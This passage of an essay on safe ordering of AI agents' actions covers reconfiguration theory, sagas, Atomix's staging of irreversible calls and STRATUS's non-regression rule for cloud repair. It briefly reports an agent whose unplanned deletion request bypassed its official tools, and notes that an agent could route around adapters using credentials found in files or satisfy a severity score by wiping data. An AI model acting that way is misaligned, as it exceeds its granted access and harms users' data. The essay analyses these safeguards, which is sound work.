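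A stricter rule, that every packet must follow either the old route or the new one in full, can be easier to analyse. For operators who can't use version numbers, Foerster and colleagues describe an efficient method that safely changes as many switches as possible under this rule. In simulations on real network layouts, however, the method could rarely complete the update.

Problems can become even harder if steps can be repeated. *On the Complexity of Reconfiguration Problems* (Ito, Demaine and colleagues, 2011) studies how to get from one acceptable arrangement to another through small changes that keep every arrangement in between acceptable. In one of its problems, an engineer may move one customer at a time between power stations with fixed capacities, without overloading any station or leaving anyone without power.

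If two stations each have a capacity of 10 and supply one customer who needs 10, the engineer can't swap the customers, because whichever one moves first overloads the other station. With a spare third station that has a capacity of 10 and that both customers can connect to, the swap takes three moves: the first customer moves to the third station, the second customer moves to the first station, and the first customer moves to the second station. Larger cases may require moving the same customers back and forth so many times that even listing the moves takes too long.

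Ito and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Change* (2013), a survey of these problems, explains that PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The time required may grow much faster. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

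Some reconfiguration problems are easy, though. Suppose an engineer wants to switch from one set of cables connecting several towns to another. Neither set contains a redundant cable, and both are within budget. Ito and colleagues prove that the engineer can always do this by swapping one cable at a time, without disconnecting a town or exceeding the budget. The number of swaps equals the number of old cables that are not in the new set.

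These hardness results concern the worst cases as problems grow, so finding an order may still be practical. Foerster and colleagues report on a tool that found safe orders in networks of up to 1,000 switches. A computer can check all the subsets of a ten-action task almost instantly if someone has specified which ones are approvable. For most agents, specifying them is likely to be harder than checking them.

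### Dead ends

Ludwig and colleagues' 2014 paper shows how looking only one step ahead can fail. In its example, only two switches can safely change at the start. If the operator changes both, the network still obeys both rules, but every remaining change would break one of them. The only successful plan changes the second switch and leaves the first for later.

The operator could escape by changing the first switch back, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message may be unable to undo that. It is then in a dead end, an approvable state from which every way of finishing the task passes through an unapprovable one.

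Some dead ends are harmless if the agent just stops. Others get worse on their own. Imagine an agent that has to move a company's database to a new server. The old server's host accepts cancellations but never withdraws them, and it switches the server off on the evening of the day it receives one. Copying the database takes most of a day, and testing the copy takes several hours more. The task has six states:

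| State | Situation | Available actions and their possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The old server works and there is no copy | Wait: Start. Copy and test: Ready, or Start if the test fails. Cancel the old server: Notice |
| Ready | The old server works and the new one has a tested copy | Wait: Ready. Switch customers over: Done, or Ready if the switch fails |
| Notice | The old server works until tonight and there is no copy | Wait: Outage. Copy: Rushed |
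| Rushed | The old server is about to go off and the copy is untested | Wait: Outage. Switch customers over: Done if the copy is good, Outage if not |
| Done | Customers use the new server | Wait: Done |
| Outage | Customers have no working database | None that helps |

This example assumes that the new server keeps its tested copy up to date and that the agent sees the result of each action. An overseer who judges each state by whether customers have a working database would reject only Outage. Customers still have a working database in Notice and Rushed, but the agent can no longer guarantee that they will keep it.

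### Finding the states that are safe to enter

A simple procedure finds such traps in advance. It starts with all the approvable states and removes each one in which no action, not even waiting, is sure to keep the agent among the remaining states. Removing a state can make others unsafe, so the procedure repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

In symbols, let $W_0$ be the set of approvable states, and let $\text{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of all possible results of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each round computes

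$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{there is an action } a \text{ with } \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}.$$

The database move takes three rounds:

1. The procedure removes Rushed, because waiting leads to Outage and switching might. It keeps Notice, because copying is sure to lead to Rushed, which was still in the set when the round began.
2. It removes Notice, because copying now leads outside the set and waiting leads to Outage.
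3. It removes nothing. Start, Ready and Done all remain, since the agent can safely wait in each of them.

The safe set is therefore Start, Ready and Done. A gate can use this set by allowing only actions whose possible results are all in it. In Start, the gate blocks the agent from cancelling the old server, even though the immediate result would be approvable. It lets the agent copy and test the database because both possible results are safe.

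If the number of states is finite, the procedure always stops, because every round except the last removes at least one state. It removes only states from which unlucky results can lead to an unapprovable state whatever the agent does. If it removes the starting state, no plan can guarantee that every state will be approvable. The overseer then has to accept some risk, add new actions or call off the task.

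Staying in a safe set doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish. An agent can satisfy the gate by waiting in Start forever. The procedure also keeps the dead end in Ludwig and colleagues' network, because the operator can leave the switches unchanged indefinitely without breaking a rule. A designer who wants to exclude dead ends needs a second check, which works backwards from the goal to find the states from which the agent can still reach it safely.

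Timeouts make the problem harder because the agent may not know which state the system is in. In Zhu and colleagues' invoice example, the agent needs an action that is safe whether or not the invoice exists. The procedure can handle this by treating each set of possible states as a single state, but six states form 63 such sets, and 20 states form more than a million.

### From databases to agents' tasks

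The seven clauses of the F1 engineers' invariant refer only to the schema and the stored data, so a program could in principle test any copy of the database against them. "Acceptable to the overseer" is much less precise. Designers can write down parts of it, such as "a tested copy exists before anyone deletes the original", but approval may also depend on something nobody thought to mention.

The engineers also knew every step that could occur. An F1 server can insert, delete, update or query rows, and an index has only four states. An agent with a command line can do almost anything its permissions allow. Nobody had planned for the PocketOS agent's deletion request, for instance. If designers don't know which actions are possible, they can't show that each one preserves an invariant.

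A safe set also depends on a complete model of what each action might do. Suppose the designers of the database move wrongly believed that the host would withdraw a cancellation on request. The agent would then seem to have a sure way back to Start, so the procedure would keep Notice in the safe set and the gate would allow the cancellation. Outside a database, an agent's model will often contain such mistakes, especially about what other people will do.

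F1's engineers began implementing the method before they wrote their formal model, and while writing the model they found two subtle bugs in the live system. F1's storage system also refused late writes, so F1 didn't rely on its servers to follow the rules, whereas an instruction in an agent's prompt works only if the agent follows it.

Agents can still benefit from this work when part of a task is as well understood as a schema change. Google's teams edited a file that described the schema they wanted, and F1's software worked out the intermediate states and carried out the steps in order. An agent could request changes the same way, without permission to change the schema directly, so it couldn't choose a bad order. The guarantee would cover only the database. If the agent also wrote to customers to say that the new search feature was ready, something else would have to hold that message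 until the index was public.

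## Booking a trip: holding back what cannot be undone

F1's engineers controlled the whole database, so they could split a change into harmless steps. An agent that books a trip depends on an airline, a hotel and a car rental firm, each with its own computers and cancellation rules. Any of them can reject a booking after the agent has booked with the others, which could leave the traveller with a hotel room in a city they can't fly to.

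### Sagas

Databases usually handle this kind of problem with a transaction, a group of steps that the database accepts or abandons as a whole. The database locks the data involved until the transaction ends. This is fine if the transaction takes milliseconds, but one that runs for hours makes anyone else who needs the data wait. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions run to amend what the saga has done so far.

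If a saga has steps $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ with compensations $C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_n$, and step $T_j$ fails without taking effect, the database runs

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a hotel room and then an airport transfer to that hotel should cancel the transfer first.

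Compensation doesn't return the world to its starting state. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a short guide for software architects, points out that other people may already have seen the intermediate states. It also describes a race in which a step times out, the saga compensates for it, and the step then succeeds, so a charge goes through after its refund.

Other people's work can also spoil a compensation that works as intended. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) gives an example with three numbers, $a=5$, $b=5$ and $c=4$, and a rule that $a$ and $b$ must both be greater than $c$.

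1. One task lowers $b$ to 4, and intends to lower $c$ next.
2. Another task copies $b$ into $a$, so $a$ is now 4.
3. The first task fails to lower $c$, so it compensates by raising $b$ back to 5.

The first task has undone its only change, but $a$ and $c$ are now both 4, which breaks the rule. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by not letting other tasks that span several databases use data a step has written until the saga has either succeeded or compensated for that step. An agent can't make people outside its system wait like this. If a colleague sees the agent's hotel reservation in a shared calendar and buys a non-refundable room in the same hotel, the colleague still has that room after the agent cancels.

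### The point of no return

A saga needs a compensation for every step, but some steps don't have one. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort steps into three kinds:

- The agent can undo the effects of a compensatable step later. A refundable hotel booking is compensatable.
- A retriable step is sure to succeed if the agent repeats it enough times. Paying money into a bank account is retriable, because accounts usually have no upper limit. Withdrawing money isn't, because the account may not have enough.
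- A pivot is neither. A non-refundable plane ticket is a pivot, because the agent can't undo the purchase and the airline may never have a seat.

The compensatable steps must come first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. A task may have at most one pivot, a condition that Zhang and colleagues credit to Mehrotra and colleagues.

This order ensures that the agent can always either finish or cancel. If a step fails before the pivot has succeeded, the agent can compensate for everything it has done. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for programmers, calls the pivot "the point of no return". Once the pivot has succeeded, the agent can no longer go back, but every remaining step is sure to succeed eventually. With two pivots, the agent could complete one and fail at the other, and then it could neither finish nor cancel.

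Suppose an agent is booking a trip with a refundable hotel, a refundable car, a non-refundable ticket and a confirmation email. These four steps have 24 possible orders, and the rule allows only the two in which the agent books the hotel and car first, in either order, then buys the ticket, then sends the email. An agent that buys the ticket first may find every hotel full, and can then neither complete the trip nor undo the purchase. In general, a task with $c$ compensatable steps, one pivot and $r$ retriable steps has $(c+r+1)!$ orders, of which the rule allows $c!\,r!$.

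The rule also determines the order of steps in a bank transfer. Suppose an agent moves \$100 from one person's account to another's. If it deposits the money first and the withdrawal then fails, it may be unable to take the deposit back, because the recipient may have spent it. The agent should withdraw first, which it can reverse by paying the money back in, and then retry the deposit until it succeeds.

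Few steps outside a bank are retriable. For example, an email to a closed account will bounce however often the agent sends it. Zhang and colleagues relax the requirement by letting a task include alternatives. In their travel example, a customer who can't rent a car from Avis takes a limousine to and from the hotel, so the non-refundable ticket isn't wasted.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. In its example, a person plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of \$5,000. Once the person approves the itinerary, agents book the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight. Language models write the code for each booking and for its compensation, and a separate agent checks each result. If a booking fails, the system cancels the affected bookings in reverse order and makes a new plan. It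 asks the person again only when it can't find a plan that satisfies the constraints.

The agents make these bookings in the order of travel, regardless of how easily each can be cancelled. By the time they find that the return flight is sold out, they have already bought the outbound one. Chang and Geng list a refund among the compensations for a flight, but many cheap tickets are non-refundable. A person who approves an itinerary also hasn't told the agents how much money they are willing to lose if half of it is cancelled.

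### How Atomix handles the confirmation email

In a saga, the designer has to put the irreversible step in the right place. Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues' system, lets the agent call its tools in any order and delays the irreversible calls itself. It connects to each tool through an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies what a call reads and changes, and how to undo the call.

In the main Atomix example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails the traveller a confirmation. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the email. Atomix handles the booking in four stages.

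1. **Execution.** Atomix passes the three reservations straight to the companies and gives the agent their real replies. It stages the email, which means that it records the message without letting it out, and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
2. **Sealing.** Once every call has returned, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction, so that nothing can join it. If another effect turns up after this, Atomix abandons the transaction.
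3. **Checking.** Atomix waits until no earlier transaction involving the same resources is still pending. It then checks that nothing the agent read has since changed.
4. **Commit or abort.** If the transaction commits, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If it aborts, for instance because the flight reservation failed, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order.

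To decide which transactions are earlier, Atomix numbers the work in sequence. For each resource $r$, such as one hotel booking, it keeps a number called the frontier, which may rise to $e$ only when every transaction that touches $r$ and has a number below $e$ has either committed or aborted. A sealed transaction $T$ may commit only if

$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T),$$

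where $R(T)$ is the set of resources it has read or may change, and $e(T)$ is its highest number.

Suppose two agents are working on the same hotel booking. Transaction 7 cancels it, while transaction 9 changes its dates and emails the new dates to the traveller. The frontier for the booking can't reach 9 until transaction 7 has finished, so Atomix holds the email. Transaction 7 then commits, changing the booking after transaction 9 read it, so Atomix aborts transaction 9 and has the agent try again. The agent then finds the booking gone. Without the check for such changes, the traveller could receive new dates for a cancelled room.

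The adapter also puts each effect into a class, which determines what Atomix does with it:

| Effect | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable, such as writing a local file | Atomix stages the change | Applies it | Discards it |
| Reversible, such as changing a database record | The tool runs | Accepts the result as final | Undoes it |
| Reversible at a cost, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee | The tool runs | Accepts the result as final | Cancels, leaving the fee to pay |
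| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the call | Lets it through | Discards it |

Holding back the email is easy because no later step depends on it. Holding back the purchase of a non-refundable ticket would be harder, because the agent would have no ticket number to give the car rental firm and the airline might sell the seat to someone else before the transaction commits.

### How well it worked

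Mohammadi and colleagues first tested how Atomix copes with faults. They used retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the simulated customer service tasks on which *POLAR* tested its gate. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes before the action took effect and sometimes afterward, in which case only the reply was lost. A task counted as cleanly finished only if it succeeded and left no duplicate effects or half-cancelled work behind.

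With a fault rate of 30% per call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%). Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again, finished 16, a statistical tie. Six other methods, including sagas, finished between 0 and 7%. Atomix and checkpoint replay also tied statistically in a larger comparison of 114 trials with a 10% fault rate, where Atomix finished 59% and checkpoint replay 54%.

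Atomix's lead over the other methods depends heavily on the conditions. One alternative combines locks, a log of changes and rollback, which returns the data the system controls to an earlier recorded state. It finished only 3% of the retail tasks at the 30% fault rate. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, it finished 48% of tasks, compared with 57% for Atomix. On OSWorld, which tests them on desktop programs, it finished 32%, compared with 37% for Atomix.

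Atomix's advantage also depends on the pattern of faults. When Mohammadi and colleagues made faults come in bursts of three, at an average rate of about 12%, Atomix finished 67% of the retail tasks and an agent with no protection finished 60%. Real outages often come in bursts, so the main test may exaggerate how much an ordinary user would gain from Atomix.

They then tested whether an email could be sent during a task that was later abandoned. They connected the agent's workflow to a real mail and web-message receiver that kept everything it received, and aborted the workflow for five reasons: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a veto just before commit, and the choice of a rival plan. They ran 100 trials for each reason, so every method had 500 chances to send a message it shouldn't have.

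| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 (40%) |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 (60%) |
| Saga | 400 (80%) |
| No protection | 500 (100%) |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that it was supposed to send, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything.

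These percentages aren't estimates of how often messages would leak in ordinary use, because for each method, a given reason for aborting caused a leak either in all 100 trials or in none. The saga leaked for four of the five reasons, which gives its 80%. It also sent the email before the decision to abort, which the ordering rule is meant to prevent. A saga that sent the email only after every other step had succeeded would presumably do better, at least when a tool fails.

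Checkpoint replay leaked after tool failures and timeouts because it reran the calls and sent the message again. This is its main practical difference from Atomix, since the two tied in the first test.

Two older methods matched Atomix's zero, so Atomix's main advantage is that it takes less work to set up. Mohammadi and colleagues needed about 17 lines of code for each tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks with a log and rollback. But one wrong label in those 17 lines was enough to produce the 60% leak.

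In simulated runs, four agents tried to cancel or change the same retail orders. With Atomix, they broke no rules in 100 runs. With a lock on each individual call instead, they broke a rule about five times per run, typically because an agent changed an order that another had just cancelled. Locking the whole workflow also prevented violations, but agents had to wait even when they were working on different orders.

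### What the hotel sees

Atomix guarantees that the traveller gets no email from the agent about an abandoned trip, but this guarantee doesn't cover the reservations. The hotel receives the booking as soon as the agent makes it, and may respond by charging a deposit, turning away another guest or sending the traveller its own confirmation. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation so that Atomix can work with companies that haven't changed their systems.

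Whether an overseer would approve these intermediate states therefore depends on how they view refundable holds. Most people who ask an agent to book a holiday would accept such holds for a few minutes. A company secretly planning to open an office in Berlin might not, because a block of hotel rooms in its name could reveal the plan, and cancelling the rooms wouldn't make it secret again. For that company, the adapter should hold back the reservation, as it would an email.

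Cancellation fees can also make a state unacceptable. An overseer might set a limit $L$ on what the agent can lose if the trip falls through. If $f_i$ is the fee for cancelling booking $i$, the invariant is

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bookings held}} f_i \leq L.$$

Suppose the fees are \$120 for the flight, \$50 for the hotel and nothing for the car, and the limit is \$150. No order of booking satisfies the invariant, because the agent holds all three bookings just before commit and could lose \$170. The agent needs a hotel with a fee of \$30 or less, or a higher limit.

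Atomix lets developers add their own check before commit, but the check for this invariant has to run earlier, before each reservation. By commit, the agent has already made the reservations and would have to pay the fees if the check failed.

The limit matters even more when an agent explores several plans at once and keeps the best. Atomix supports this, and Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with up to 16 parallel plans. The tests used files, database records and a mailbox, and the rejected plans left no changes in any of them. But if each of 16 plans reserved a hotel room, the traveller would briefly hold 16 rooms, and 15 would have to be cancelled, perhaps for a fee.

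Cancelling can fail as well. Microsoft warns that a failed compensation can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Atomix can't prevent this, but it reports when it happens, so an overseer can at least ring the hotel about a reservation that is still open. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at a rate of 30%, and Atomix correctly labelled all 600 transactions as clean or unresolved. When they switched the labelling off, it wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean.

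### Two purchases that cannot be undone

Suppose the traveller wants to fly to Berlin for a concert, and neither the plane ticket nor the concert ticket is refundable. Atomix can hold both purchases until everything else is ready, but it then has to make them one after the other. If the airline accepts and the concert is sold out, the traveller has a useless plane ticket. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which purchase went through.

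Software on the agent's side can't solve this problem by itself. The two companies have to cooperate, and databases have a standard way of doing so called two-phase commit:

1. A coordinator asks each participant to prepare. A participant that agrees promises that it will be able to complete the transaction, and locks whatever it needs to keep that promise.
2. If all of them agree, the coordinator tells them to commit. If any refuses, it tells them all to abort.

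The coordinator collects every participant's promise to commit before anything irreversible happens, so no participant can back out after another has committed. But a participant that has promised can no longer decide on its own whether to commit or abort. If the coordinator crashes between the two phases, the participant has to keep its data locked until it hears back. An airline has little reason to let a stranger's agent lock its seats indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some databases have no prepared state, so they may abandon their part of the task at any time.

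Try-confirm-cancel is less demanding. Each company offers three operations: "try" makes a temporary reservation, "confirm" turns it into a purchase, and "cancel" releases it. The agent tries to reserve both tickets. If both reservations succeed, it confirms them. Otherwise, it cancels any reservation it holds. Companies usually let these reservations expire in case an agent never confirms or cancels them.

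Buying a non-refundable ticket in one step is a pivot, and the ordering rule allows only one pivot per task. Try-confirm-cancel replaces each pivot with a compensatable step (the temporary reservation) and a retriable one (the confirmation). The trip to the concert then has no pivots, and the order "try, try, confirm, confirm" is safe, but only if both companies honour their reservations until the agent has confirmed them. If the concert reservation expires after the agent has confirmed the flight, the traveller again has a useless plane ticket. The two confirmations also happen at different moments, so the overseer must accept a brief state in which only one ticket is final.

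Mohammadi and colleagues note that most web services and mail servers offer neither method. The agent can still reduce the risk by choosing which ticket to buy first. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that purchases $A$ and $B$ fail, and suppose that the failures are independent and that the agent stops if the first purchase fails. Buying $A$ first leaves the traveller with only one ticket with probability $(1-p_A)\,p_B$. Buying $B$ first does so with probability $(1-p_B)\,p_A$. The difference is

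$$(1-p_A)\,p_B - (1-p_B)\,p_A = p_B - p_A,$$

so the agent should start with the purchase that is more likely to fail. If the concert purchase fails 10% of the time and the flight purchase 1%, buying the concert ticket first leaves the traveller with one ticket in 0.9% of cases, compared with 9.9% the other way round. If one useless ticket would cost much more than the other, the agent should weigh these chances by the cost.

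Atomix instead releases held calls in the order the agent made them. An agent that writes the confirmation email before ordering a non-refundable ticket may therefore tell the traveller about a flight it then fails to buy.

### Outside the adapters

These guarantees apply only to calls that pass through an adapter. A raw web request like the PocketOS agent's would bypass an adapter written for Railway's official tools. To rely on Atomix, an overseer would also have to take away the agent's other routes to the outside world, including any credentials it might find in a file.

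The adapters have to be accurate. If an adapter lists too many resources, transactions wait longer than necessary. If it lists too few, Atomix fails to detect conflicts between transactions, which in one test led to 66 rule violations in 200 trials. Atomix also doesn't check whether a trip makes sense, so it will commit a booking for the wrong week unless the developer adds a check on the content of the task. The Cordon system, discussed below, focuses mainly on checks of this kind.

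Few agents have anything like this protection. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 provide any rollback mechanism. Some of those 27 restore only the agent's own memory or workflow, so rollback of external effects is even rarer.

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 38 products that people use to run agents. None of them can compensate for the external effects of an agent's actions. He also examined 12 research systems, including Atomix. Such compensation had been tested in three of them, but he found no public report of anyone using Atomix for real work. Language models did most of the classification, and Hapuarachchi, who helped to build one of the research systems, checked it himself.

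He also collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in real runs. Only 19 describe a full recovery. Most of the reports come from sites where users report faults, so they show how recovery fails, but not how often it fails in general. One person used the undo command in Aider, a coding agent, to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in one of 27 reports. Using logs led to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports, with no outright failures, because people could read what the agent had done and repair the damage themselves.

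## Repairing a failing cloud service without making it worse

An agent repairing a broken online shop starts from an unacceptable state, unlike an agent booking a trip, which starts with nothing booked. Customers are already seeing error pages, and if the agent undoes everything it has done, the error pages come back. If every state must meet a fixed standard, the agent can't comply, because the starting state already falls short.

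*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed standard with a relative one. STRATUS is a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services without waiting for a person. Its rule, transactional non-regression, is that a repair must not leave the service worse than it was before.

### Scoring a failure

STRATUS repairs services that run on Kubernetes, a platform that keeps copies of programs running across many machines. A detection agent notices the failure, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, a mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses repairs that don't work. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

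The rule needs a number for how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about, say, response times) and $L$ the set of unhealthy machines. The weights can be any positive numbers. A complete outage has infinite severity.

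Each repair plan runs as a transaction of at most $K$ commands:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$.
2. It runs the commands, which leave the service in state $s_{\text{post}}$.
3. It commits if the service is still up and $\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \leq \mu(s_{\text{pre}})$. Otherwise, the undo agent restores $s_{\text{pre}}$.

In this example with made-up scores, all the weights are 1, and the shop starts with four alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy machine.

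| Moment | Severity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | The mitigation agent tries a restart |
| After the restart | 9 | The score has risen, so the undo agent reverses the repair |
| After the undo | 7 | The mitigation agent tries a configuration change |
| After the configuration change | 3 | The score has fallen, so the transaction commits |

The next transaction has to end at 3 or below, so small increases can't add up over many repairs.

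Let $b$ be the failure's severity when the detection agent first found it. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity never exceeds $b$ between transactions. It starts at $b$, reading doesn't change it, a committed transaction can't raise it, and an aborted one restores its previous value. An agent that undid every repair would also keep severity at or below $b$, so the proof doesn't show that STRATUS will fix anything.

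### What the guarantee needs

Chen and colleagues state three assumptions:

- **Exclusive access.** Only one agent at a time may change the service.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo agent restores the recorded state exactly.
- **Bounded length.** No transaction has more than $K$ commands. They set $K$ to 20, because success rates in their tests stopped improving much after about 15 steps.

The proof uses only the first two. The third limits how complex a transaction can get and how long it keeps the other agents waiting.

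A lock enforces exclusive access. To make undo possible, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. Each entry holds a command and the earlier state of whatever the command changed. Undoing a change is easier on Kubernetes than elsewhere because engineers describe the arrangement they want and the platform works towards it, so the undo agent can resubmit the old description.

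STRATUS is supposed to refuse any action that can't be undone, or convert it into one that can. For instance, if the mitigation agent tries to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead. STRATUS also blocks some commands, such as deleting a namespace, which would remove a whole group of resources. It rejects commands chained in one line because there are too many possible combinations to check.

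The proof also relies on an unlisted assumption that the service won't get worse by itself. The step about reading assumes that the service stays the same if the agents don't change it. But a disk can fill up while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, and severity can go from 7 to 10 without any agent touching the service. The lock doesn't stop customers from sending more traffic, or stop a human engineer working on the same failure from changing the service.

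This also makes the comparison less reliable. If an unrelated fault appears during a good repair, the score may rise and the undo agent will reverse the repair. If an unrelated fault clears up during a bad repair, the bad repair may commit.

### What customers see during a repair

Chen and colleagues prove their result for "externally visible" states, but by this they mean states visible to the other agents. Customers keep using the service while a transaction runs. If $C$ is the set of moments when no transaction is running, the guarantee is

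$$\mu(s_t) \leq b \quad \text{for every } t \in C,$$

whereas an overseer who cares about every customer would want it for every $t$.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with example severity scores. In one repair, the agent switches off all copies of a program, patches it and starts three new copies. Severity goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so the transaction commits. In another, the patch is bad, and severity goes from 15 to 24 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Both repairs satisfy the rule, although customers get worse service for a while.

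A rule that covered every moment would forbid the first repair, even though it works. The agent might be able to replace the copies one at a time instead, so some are always running. But then the old and new versions have to work side by side, which is the problem F1's engineers solved with intermediate schemas.

These temporary harms can spread. Bindschaedler (*Rebooting Microreboot*, 2026) analysed records of requests at Alibaba and found that restarting one service typically affects eight services, and in the worst case 177. He also points out that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. The undo agent can restore a configuration, but not a sale the shop lost because its payment page was down.

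The 20-command limit doesn't cap this harm, since a single command can switch off a service for an hour. An overseer could add a severity ceiling, so that the agent stops and undoes its work as soon as severity passes, say, 25. This would have stopped the bad patch at severity 30 and let the good one finish. The ceiling still wouldn't be guaranteed to hold at every moment, because one command can push severity far past it before the agent takes a measurement.

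### How often the repairs worked

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which run applications on test clusters and introduce faults. They compared it with each benchmark's own agents and with two others, ReAct and Flash. All the agents below used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Benchmark | Agent | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ReAct | 23.1% |
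| | Flash | 38.5% |
| | AIOpsLab's own agent | 46.2% |
| | STRATUS | 69.2% |
| ITBench (18 problems) | ITBench's own agent | 9.2% |
| | STRATUS | 50.0% |

STRATUS also did better than the benchmarks' own agents with two weaker models. However, on AIOpsLab it took about 14 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the benchmark's own agent, and cost \$0.88 instead of \$0.21.

STRATUS's lead on AIOpsLab is three problems out of 13, and it depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. STRATUS repaired 69.2% of the problems at a temperature of zero, but only between 33.3% and 56.4% at four higher settings.

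The more interesting test is what happened when Chen and colleagues removed the undo:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries, but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying was nearly useless unless the undo agent first reversed the failed attempt's changes. In one published run, for example, someone had redeployed a hotel booking application without its storage classes, the settings that tell Kubernetes how to create disks, so its databases couldn't start. The mitigation agent created one of the missing classes but chose the wrong type of storage. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the type afterwards, so the mistake would have obstructed the next attempt. The undo agent deleted the faulty class, and on the second attempt the mitigation agent created all six classes correctly.

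The record of this run has no severity scores. STRATUS reversed the first attempt because the application still failed its health checks, whereas the formal rule allows a repair that doesn't help to remain as long as severity hasn't risen. The run therefore supports undoing failed attempts, but it doesn't show whether comparing severity scores works.

Retries also hurt customers. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of the problems. In a live service, customers would have experienced at least five failed repairs in each of those cases.

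On ITBench, removing the undo made no difference to the success rate. An agent that only restarts programs leaves little to undo, and Chen and colleagues explain that in eight of the 18 problems, the agent could clear the alerts by restarting the failing programs, because the benchmark's injected faults didn't survive a restart.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also built STRATUS, tested it with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 problems, 34 of which came from AIOpsLab and ITBench. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, slightly more than the 75.6% for Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model. They credit the undo-and-retry mechanism, but they didn't test STRATUS without it.

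They then added noise: brief disturbances unrelated to the failure, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible fault they found, which was sometimes noise. A real cloud has many such disturbances, so the results with noise are probably the better guide to live use.

Nobody seems to have published results from live use. Hapuarachchi counted 56 recovery guarantees across the 12 research systems he examined. Twelve of the guarantees have a formal definition or proof, but he found no evidence from practical use for any of the 56.

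### Harms the score leaves out

A severity score measures only what its designers chose to include. Suppose a shop's database won't start because one of its files is damaged, and an agent replaces the database's disk with an empty one. The shop loses its orders, but the database starts, the alerts clear and severity falls from 7 to 0, so this is a perfect repair by the formal rule.

Chen and colleagues' main defence doesn't depend on the severity score. However the deletion would affect severity, STRATUS should refuse to delete the disk or keep the data somewhere it can be recovered. The protection belongs outside the score, but it works only if the rules cover the harmful command. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with the outside world. Restoring a Kubernetes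 configuration wouldn't bring back records deleted by a command inside the database, like the company bookings that a Railway customer lost.

As another defence, STRATUS combines several checks. Before it declares a repair finished, it checks that the alert has cleared, that users' requests succeed and that the programs are running. In one AIOpsLab problem, every program was running but 115 of 117 test requests failed because one service had started the wrong program file. The mitigation agent kept looking and found the mistake. Together, the checks catch more than any one would alone, but all three could still pass if an online shop's requests succeeded but returned an empty order history for every customer.

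The restarts on ITBench show that this problem occurs in practice. Clark and colleagues note that restarting can clear an alert without fixing the defect, and Chen and colleagues accept that it may fail when a fault is persistent, such as a wrong setting or a broken machine. Chen and colleagues also warn that without non-regression, side effects that trigger no alert may go unnoticed. But non-regression doesn't catch them either if the repair commits, because they may not raise the score.

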